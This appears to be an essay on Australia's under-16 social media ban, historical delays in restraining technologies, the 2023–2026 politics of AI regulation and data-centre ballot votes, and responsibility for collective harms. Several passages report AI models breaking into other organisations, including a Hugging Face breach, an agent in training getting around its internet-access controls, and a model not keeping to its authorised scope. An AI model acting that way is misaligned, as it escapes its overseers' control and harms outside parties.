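The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell only slightly. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*, nearly 86 per cent used at least one platform before the law and more than 81 per cent did afterwards. Use stayed high because people can watch a lot on YouTube or TikTok without an account. Among children who kept an account, half said the platform had not asked their age, and 37 per cent had listed themselves as 16 or over. Most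 children said the law had made no difference to them. eSafety also found that use of messaging and online games had risen, which suggests some children switched to those.

The fall in accounts may be larger or smaller than a fifth. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gave earlier figures from the same regulator, in which ownership fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. eSafety compared Australia before and after the law, so its figures could include unrelated changes, such as the end of the summer holidays.

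Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it to address this problem. The groups are nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so the law would probably be the cause of any sudden difference at 16. The study followed 408 adolescents and found no meaningful difference. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. CNA's *85% of kids in Australia still using social media* (2026) points out that the study had too few participants on either side of the cut-off to detect a modest effect. The design would also miss any effect shared by both groups, such as 16-year-olds seeing fewer posts because their 15-year-old friends post less.

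After three months, most children told eSafety that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all, and there may be no large effect. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of existing research have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Small average links can hide serious harm to a few children, as the Holdsworth case shows, but a limit for every child might be a clumsy way to prevent that harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars and change its products to settle claims that it had deliberately built in addictive features, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026). The settlement does not prove harm, because a company may settle to avoid a trial.

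The Australian government blames the companies for the weak results. It has raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million, and The Straits Times reported in October that the communications minister expected the regulator to take five platforms to court (*Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). On 3 November the High Court began hearing two challenges to the law, one by the forum Reddit and one by a rights group that says the law takes away young people's freedom of political communication (McGuirk 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

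Supporters say three months is too short to judge the law. CNA's commentary compares it with Britain's new ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, which does little for today's smokers but may produce a generation that never starts. On that view, the fall in the share of children who think everybody else is on social media matters more than the number of accounts. The comparison is reasonable, but smoking fell over decades of rising taxes and advertising bans, and a government can't tax something that is free to use.

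Other governments haven't waited for the results. Britain plans its own restrictions for spring 2027, according to Biometric Update's *New data on age check circumvention helps build case for platform accountability*. Australia is moving from age limits to rules on platform design. In October 2026 its lower house passed a bill that would make platforms protect children from features such as endless scrolling and from chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, according to *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* (정 and 신, 2026), a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS.

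### From first warning to first limit

*Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases like these and argues that governments usually had reasonable grounds for concern long before they acted. In one well-known case, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999.

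The length of the delay depends on the warning chosen as the starting point, so for most cases the table gives two figures, one from an early warning by specialists and one from a later warning that reached more people or brought better evidence. Each limit is dated to the year a government adopted it.

| Case | Early warning | Later warning | First binding limit | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
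| Textile machines | 1811, Luddite attacks | – | None on the machines | – |
| Leaded petrol | 1922, health officials' letters | 1965, Patterson's paper | 1973, US rule | 51 or 8 |
| Nuclear power | 1957, US accident study | 1971, criticism of emergency cooling | 1978, Austrian vote | 21 or 7 |
| Car design | 1937, Straith's paper | 1965, Nader's book | 1966, US law | 29 or 1 |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | – | 1978, US aerosol ban | 4 |
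| Social media | 2011, US paediatricians | 2017, Harris's talk | 2024, Australian law | 13 or 7 |

Car safety is the second slowest case when counted from Straith and the fastest when counted from Nader. Leaded petrol is the slowest either way, but its delay is 48 years when counted from the 1925 conference and about as long as the one for social media when counted from 1965. The 48-year figure, which critics of the industry would naturally choose, overstates how long officials ignored proof, because the critics of 1925 could prove harm only to workers. Counting from 1965 leaves out the forty years in which the industry controlled most of the research that might have supplied the proof.

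The delay before a technology is restrained also depends on which limit is counted. For CFCs, it was 4 years to the American aerosol ban and 13 to the Montreal Protocol. For nuclear power, it was arguably zero, since reactors needed a licence from the beginning.

Historians also choose first warnings with hindsight. Knowing that lead was dangerous, they search the archives for the first person who said so. An official in 1925 received that warning along with others that turned out to be wrong, without knowing which were right. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four in which regulators had acted against a harm that didn't exist. This suggests that regulators seldom act on baseless warnings, but it doesn't show how many warnings were baseless, because regulators ignored most of those. The count would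 also leave out a case like nuclear power, where the danger was real but the restraint probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

The delays don't support the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle to restraint. People identified the dangers of textile machines, leaded petrol and reactors early, but none of the three was restrained quickly. This is partly because the delays are counted from the first warning, so an early warning makes them longer. But with leaded petrol, where the evidence is fullest, officials had a serious warning, a small industry and an alternative fuel at the same time, and restraint still took decades.

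### Five conditions for restraint

People often cite five conditions to explain why some technologies are restrained quickly: a substitute, visible harm, few producers, organised victims, and an event that forces a decision. The entries in the table are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Case | Substitute | Visible harm | Few producers | Organised victims | Triggering event |
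|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but it hurt the cause |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Only to workers | Yes | No | Yes, in 1924, without lasting effect |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car design | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFCs | For aerosols at first | Not until 1985 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social media | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

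Having few producers doesn't explain why some technologies were limited faster than others, because every case except the Luddites' involved only a few. The slowest limit applied to a product that one company controlled for more than twenty years. A government can easily find and regulate a single producer, but that producer also has strong reasons to pay for the research and to fight in court.

Organised victims seem to matter less than one would expect. The Luddites were the best organised and lost, since few of them could vote and Parliament opposed them. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol without pressure from organised skin cancer patients. In the Australian case, bereaved parents probably did speed things up, but the government already knew most voters agreed with them. Visible harm isn't necessary either, since CFCs had done none that anyone could see in 1978. Nor does it always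 bring quick action, since people watched cars kill for half a century before Congress acted.

Substitutes explain more, but only if companies that could obstruct a restriction can profit from them. Carmakers could still sell cars with padded dashboards. Aerosol makers had other propellants, and DuPont came to expect good business from replacements for CFCs. In the 1920s, alcohol could have replaced lead in petrol, but anyone could make it, whereas General Motors had a patent on the lead additive. The politics changed when carmakers needed unleaded petrol for their own reasons. By contrast, a limit on under-16s gives a platform nothing to sell in place of the accounts it closes, which may be one reason so many platforms failed to ask children their age.

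Most of the limits came shortly after a triggering event, and such events may determine when a government takes a step it could have taken earlier. But the refinery deaths of 1924 were also a triggering event, and they led to a pause of about a year. Triggering events seem most effective when a remedy that producers can accept is already available. In 1966 Congress had decades of crash research to draw on, and in 1987 negotiators had an earlier ozone treaty and a list of chemicals to cut.

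This account of the six cases is plausible but proves very little. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. With so few cases, a pattern can also easily appear by chance. Suppose that three of the cases are fast and three are slow, and that each condition is present in three cases at random. Each condition then has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating the fast cases from the slow ones, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

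The selection of cases makes this worse. Most of them are famous because somebody eventually restrained the technology, and the European Environment Agency likewise chose mostly hazards that had proved real. This leaves out technologies that people warned about but never restrained, and harmless ones that governments restricted for no good reason. A better test would take every alarm that doctors and scientists raised in, say, 1925 or 1974, record which of the five conditions held at the time, and follow each one forward to see whether the harm was real and whether anyone acted. This would be slow, and nobody seems to have done it on a large scale.

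## From public worry to limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

Most Americans have wanted more regulation of AI since at least 2023, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no law to govern frontier AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of towns did restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers where AI companies train and run their models. Public opinion strongly favours restrictions on both, so it can't by itself explain why only data centres were subject to binding limits.

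### Why a majority may not get its way

Politicians can safely ignore what most voters want on an issue if those voters choose candidates based on other issues. In June 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the issues that mattered most to them from a list of sixteen. One per cent chose AI first and 3 per cent chose it second, while 29 per cent chose cost of living first and 17 per cent chose it second. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters want stricter rules on AI but only one will choose a candidate because of that issue. A senator who opposes the rules risks losing one vote, and may receive campaign money that wins several others.

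For most of 2026, neither party "owned" AI. Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle it, which gives that party a reason to keep the issue in the news. *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reported Politico's finding that more than 200 data centres were going up in competitive House districts, and said neither party knew how to handle the fallout. By August, candidates of both parties were attacking each other over data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a Republican in Wisconsin who called his opponent "data center David Crowley", and another in Wyoming who won his primary after calling for a federal ban.

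Democrats may since have gained the advantage. An exit poll by Hart Research put them 21 points ahead on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that published the poll, wants Democrats to take up the issue, so the size of the lead needs independent confirmation.

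The opponents of regulation are few, but they have a lot at stake and can organise easily. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with large interests tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little to gain. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. It backed candidates from both parties (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, more than any individual had ever given in one election cycle, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as to candidates who favoured AI, so most of it can't be counted as spending against AI rules.

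Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 in ballot votes on data centres. The true ratio may have been much lower, but the companies still lost almost everywhere. Money probably has more influence on a bill in committee, which few voters follow, than on a ballot question.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a social problem rises and falls, often with little change in the problem itself. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

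1. Specialists are alarmed, but hardly anyone else has noticed the problem.
2. An event alarms the public, and people are confident that a determined effort will solve it.
3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest falls as some people lose heart and others get bored.
5. Another issue takes over, but the laws and agencies that governments created at the height of the alarm mostly survive.

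Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle if they hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and weren't exciting enough to hold attention. Catastrophic AI risk fits the first two conditions, since few people have suffered serious harm from AI so far and about half of American adults use chatbots. It fits the third less well, because between July and September 2026 companies kept disclosing new cases in which their models had broken into other organisations, and each case gave journalists a new story.

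If Downs is right, worry about catastrophic AI will fade as people learn what they would have to give up to limit it, unless accidents keep reviving the worry. Worry about data centres should last longer, because electricity bills come every month and go to nearly every household. The theory also implies that campaigners have limited time to get laws passed. But it is hard to disprove, because Downs didn't say how long each stage lasts, so a believer can always say that an issue that hasn't faded will fade later. A fair test would be whether the share of voters who name AI as a top issue falls over the next few years while companies keep releasing stronger models.

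### Letters and statements

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

No laboratory announced a pause after the letter called for one. Musk signed it in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time". By his account, the company was partly doing what the letter asked, for its own reasons, but it declined to promise a pause. Nobody outside OpenAI could check his account. The letter did bring the idea of a pause to the Senate, where Richard Blumenthal dismissed it.

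In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement asking only that the world make the risk of extinction from AI a priority. This made it easy to sign, even for the heads of companies that had no intention of slowing down. Five months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. The statement probably helped, but the release of ChatGPT would have pushed governments in the same direction. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

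In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Sanders and Casar later proposed a permanent ban in their bill, which has not become law.

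By the summer of 2026 the usual request had become milder. An open letter in July was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay by Dario Amodei in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. To "pace" AI development is to control its speed, without a commitment to stop. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the step a company can take alone without falling behind, whereas a slower pace requires rivals to agree. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators, and Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

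### Company pauses

Companies did pause in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong:

- In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th.
- The same month, Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.
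- In September, after an agent in training had got around controls on its internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped running them with access to tools. It said it would resume when it had better safeguards.
- Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because in internal tests it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.
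- On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

These pauses disprove the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping even briefly. The companies gave something up, since each sells access to its latest model and its rivals kept working. But the pauses are small compared with what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. Anthropic's minimum delay is about a quarter of the six months they asked for, and it covers one company instead of every company.

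The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. Anthropic had once pledged to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor and Transformer reported. This made the argument from competition company policy. The later delay shows that Anthropic was still willing to wait in some circumstances, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

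### State laws, the accord and the president

The first American laws on frontier AI came from the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and that protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue.

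New York's legislature passed its own bill in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has acted on existing harms. Since August 2025 it has barred companies from offering AI as a therapist, and since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

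The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to disclose what they do and don't stop them from training stronger models. Even so, the industry's allies in Washington tried to override such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

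Trump's own measure is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which he signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same week he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had already said that the country was not "going to be putting on brakes". The accord could still matter, because critics can use a broken public promise against a company. It includes no commitment to slow down, though most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to go more slowly.

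### Data centres on the ballot

Residents have had far more success against data centres. To build one, an AI company needs land, electricity and usually zoning approval, which a town council or its voters can refuse. In September 2025, Google withdrew a plan for 468 acres in Indianapolis shortly before the council was due to vote on it. A few weeks later, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another nearby. At that time, 44 per cent of Americans would welcome a data centre in their area, according to a poll reported by Fortune (2025). A year later, 65 per cent opposed one in a survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

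On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in ten states. By Mills's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Trackers disagree about what counts as a measure. Lundry, a pollster who followed every vote on election night, counts 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), with opponents winning 46. His breakdown shows that the margin of victory depended on the question.

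| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87 |
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79 |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Temporary pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74 |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Rules on procedure that never mention data centres | 5 | 51 |

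The single defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, belongs in the last row. About three-quarters of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Several news reports called this a win for the industry, but the measure didn't mention data centres, and some voters may have disliked the extra procedure.

Ohio had 21 of Lundry's 47 measures. In Wilmington, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 per cent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning. In Ashville, a similar share threw out the village's agreement with a company that planned two data centres and a gas plant. Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80 per cent in favour, according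 to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Voters in Piqua removed their mayor and two council members.

These votes don't measure national opinion. Lundry puts the total at roughly 260,000 ballots, which would be about a quarter of one per cent of the votes cast if turnout was near that of 2022. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so towns where opponents were already organised were the most likely to vote. National polls that allow a neutral answer also find majorities against a local data centre, but smaller ones than the median of 77 per cent in these votes. In a CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63 per cent didn't want one nearby and 13 per cent did.

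### What the votes stopped

Mother Jones overstated the votes against data centres when it reported that voters outside Harwood had either banned them or halted every planned facility in their towns. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that many of the measures apply only above 25 megawatts or for 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that already have approval. WVXU expects Ohio's permitted projects to go ahead largely as planned, and the state has more than 200 projects planned or under construction.

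Earlier bans had also stopped little. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) counts more than 300 local bans, which had delayed just three developments. Their combined demand was 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts companies expect to bring into use by 2027. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts more than 500 places with bans or pauses. If that is right, each ban appears to have had even less effect. A town can pass a ban when it has no project to block, and a developer who loses one site can try another. These figures also exclude projects that companies dropped before any vote, as Google did in Indianapolis.

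The limits may even help owners of existing data centres. According to the National Law Review, these owners face less competition and can charge higher rents if new data centres become harder to build. The 25-megawatt threshold also allows what many people think of as a normal data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are now looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest sites face delays.

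Still, these limits are binding, and some will be hard to undo. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Downs's terms, voters have put part of the public mood into law before it can fade. Arkansas and North Dakota scheduled further local votes for December.

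### Bills, water or AI

In October 2026 the polling firm TrueDot asked registered voters what worried them about data centres. Lundry reports that 23 per cent named higher electricity bills, 15 per cent harm from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. Another survey, reported in Talking Points Memo, let people explain their objections in their own words, and 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 per cent utility costs.

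The surveys' figures for bills differ, perhaps because people are more likely to choose "higher bills" from a list than to think of it themselves. Their figures for AI are similar, with about one person in seven giving it as a reason. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and might prefer people to worry about something other than its products, but the figure was slightly lower in the other survey, which OpenAI didn't pay for. Neither question separates fear of losing control of AI from dislike of chatbots or of billionaires.

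Attitudes to AI probably matter more than these reasons suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit poll that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to one. This could be the affect heuristic, with people who dislike AI judging that its buildings use more water and make more noise. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

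Many people who want AI development to continue don't want a data centre near their home. In the CNBC survey, 55 per cent of Trump's "MAGA" supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 per cent wanted a pause. Only 29 per cent would support a data centre within ten miles of home. Lundry notes that New Jersey voters polled by Stockton University were split 40 to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. People often object to having prisons and power stations nearby too.

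Opposing a data centre lets people act on several complaints at once. Lundry argues that people can't vote against the price of groceries but can vote against a building they expect to raise their bills. Another complaint is that politicians don't listen, which 28 per cent of TrueDot's sample said had affected their vote, compared with 23 per cent who named data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

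### Fifty-six per cent and one per cent

After the election, polls supported opposite conclusions about how much AI had mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Buchanan reported from Cygnal's polling that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues for the higher figure, but in October NBC had found that only 3 per cent considered AI data centres the country's most important issue.

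| Poll | What people answered | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll (Lundry) | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56 |
| AP Voter Poll (Lundry) | AI data centres were crucial | about 25 |
| TrueDot, half the sample (Lundry) | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57 |
| TrueDot, other half (Lundry) | Data centres influenced their vote, when first asked whether they had done so at all | 33 |
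| TrueDot (Lundry) | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3 |
| NBC, October (Reason) | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3 |
| Cygnal (Mills) | AI was what drove their vote | 1 |

The NBC and Cygnal polls are compatible because their questions differed. NBC had voters rate each issue separately, so they could call as many as they liked a major factor. Ninety per cent did so for government corruption, 89 per cent for the cost of living, 74 per cent for the war in Iran and 73 per cent for immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came last, at 56 per cent. These percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues a major factor. Cygnal's figure is for what drove people's votes, and a voter who is angry about her electricity bill and blames a data centre would probably count that as cost of living.

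TrueDot's experiment shows how much the wording affects the answers. The firm split 1,952 voters at random. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the others whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 per cent said they had. With nearly a thousand people in each half, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 24 points. People tend to say an issue mattered when the question presumes that it did. OpenAI's sponsorship may have affected TrueDot's choice of questions, but not the random split.

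The broadcasters' own pages support the middle position. CBS News (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. When voters had to pick a single issue, however, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to its early election-night results. CBS and NBC have shared one exit poll in past elections, so their matching figures may come from the same interviews and shouldn't count as two findings. A separate survey of 3,000 midterm voters by Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, also found that the cost of living motivated more people than anything else.

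The 56 per cent is a fair measure of how many voters cared somewhat about AI and data centres, and the 1 per cent is a fair measure of how many cared about AI more than any other issue. Neither figure measures how many people would have voted differently if the issue hadn't existed.

### Whether the issue changed who won

A few voters can decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted by 50 per cent to 45.1, after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so about 2.5 per cent of voters could have produced Brown's lead by switching. Nationally, 3 per cent of voters named data centres as their top issue. But many such voters would have backed Brown anyway, and it was a very good year for Democrats, who won their largest majority in Congress in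 half a century.

Other evidence on candidates is mixed. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal pause on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They don't count the supporters of a pause who lost, so the figure doesn't show whether the policy helped. Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. This could be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, or because candidates in difficult districts were more likely to campaign on the issue.

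Researchers reported in Talking Points Memo that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. They ran the survey in August, and people who had already chosen the Democratic candidate may have adopted her view of data centres, as research on elite cues would predict.

An issue that few people put first can change policy if politicians believe, even without proof, that it loses them votes. An internal memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee, quoted by Truthout, called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It predicted that if Husted lost and data centres were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed data centres for years but paused new connections to the grid before losing to Gina Hinojosa, who promised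 to stop approving data centres. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro had also courted developers, but he imposed new rules in August after his opponent attacked him, and he went on to win.

The new Congress will have to decide whether to treat the vote as being about AI. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The president, who defends data centres, can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would almost certainly need Republican votes. Those votes may be easier to find for limits on data centres. In the CBS exit poll, 62 per cent of Republicans opposed having one in their community, and the CNBC survey suggests that Trump's most loyal supporters would rather the companies kept developing AI, but somewhere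 else.

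## Who is responsible when nobody chose the outcome

In November 2026 voters in dozens of towns decided whether to allow data centres, but nobody has ever held a vote on whether to build frontier AI. If it does serious harm, people will ask why we let it happen, and the answer depends on what they mean by "we" and "let". "We" could mean the engineers, the owners of the companies, the officials who made no rules, the customers, or everyone who voted on other matters. "Let" can cover three different things:

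- Causing a harm: the makers of leaded petrol caused harm by selling it.
- Allowing a harm: Congress could have banned leaded petrol in the 1920s and did not.
- Neglecting a duty to prevent or repair a harm: people can have this duty without having caused or allowed anything. A city council ought to replace its lead water pipes even if its predecessors laid them a century ago.

### The problem of many hands

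When many people each contribute a small part to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but companies have the same problem. At OpenAI, the people who made the models more likely to attack software were probably not the ones who built the isolated test environment, and the executives who wanted quick results may have done neither. As far as anyone knows, none of them decided to break into Hugging Face.

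When nobody chose an outcome, people often blame either the person at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, finds both answers inadequate. A political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and the search for others responsible often stops there. If only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each did. Thompson prefers the ordinary test for individuals, under which people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it, by acting or failing to act, and were neither compelled nor ignorant.

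More people meet this test if investigators describe the outcome narrowly. No single person caused all the damage from the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but investigators can more easily find out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than executives might hope. Thompson argues that some kinds of mistake are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even without knowing who will make them. OpenAI's executives reportedly had even more reason to expect a mistake, because two employees had warned them before the breach.

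Thompson accepts that individual mistakes rarely account for the full scale of a disaster. He therefore wants investigators to separate people's errors from defects in how the organisation works, then make named people responsible for finding and fixing those defects, so that it is clear whom to blame next time if they neglect the job. He criticises the commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks for refusing to single anyone out. It wrote that "information was not shared", so a reformer could not tell whose job to change.

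The board committees that AI companies promised in the White House accord resemble Thompson's overseers, except that no court can make the companies keep them. His remedy also works best inside one organisation, and no board oversees a race between companies.

### Blame and forward-looking responsibility

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) asks who is responsible for conditions in the sweatshops that make much of the world's clothing, when no single organisation is in charge. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners said that rivals would undercut them if they paid more, and governments said that investors would go elsewhere if they enforced the law. Executives at AI companies now say something similar about slowing down.

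One of the two kinds of responsibility Young distinguishes is backward-looking, which she calls the liability model. It identifies the people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm, so that others can punish them or make them pay, and by implication it clears everyone else. Young thinks this is the right way to treat a manager who has workers beaten. But sweatshops also exist because millions of people follow normal rules of business and shopping, and punishing one manager leaves those rules in place.

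For outcomes that nobody chose, Young proposes forward-looking responsibility, a duty to change the process that produced them. Everyone who takes part in the process shares this duty, even if they aren't guilty of anything. They can only carry it out together, since one shopper's boycott changes nothing, and those with more power over the process have more responsibility. Young includes the victims, because sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in reform and know the factories best, though they may need help from people the factory owners can't threaten.

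Young also thinks that blame often backfires, because people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse. This is plausible, but a company could also avoid discussing its own responsibility by saying that AI safety is everybody's job. Young guards against this by keeping the liability model for those who did wrong and by tying responsibility to power. She admits that she has not worked out how much each person must do. This is a serious gap, since most people take part in many unjust processes and have little time for any of them.

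Forward-looking responsibility suits the most serious AI risks better than blame does, because the worst harms have not happened. Someone can still deserve blame for risking other people's lives, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### Why past harms look foreseeable

Blame for a past outcome depends on what people could have foreseen, and knowing the outcome distorts our judgement of that. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. He told each of the other four groups that a different outcome was the true one.

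Among the English-speaking students, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The corresponding estimates for a Gurkha victory were 21 and 38 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across the events, people who believed an outcome had happened thought it more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Being told the result also changed which facts in the story students thought had mattered.

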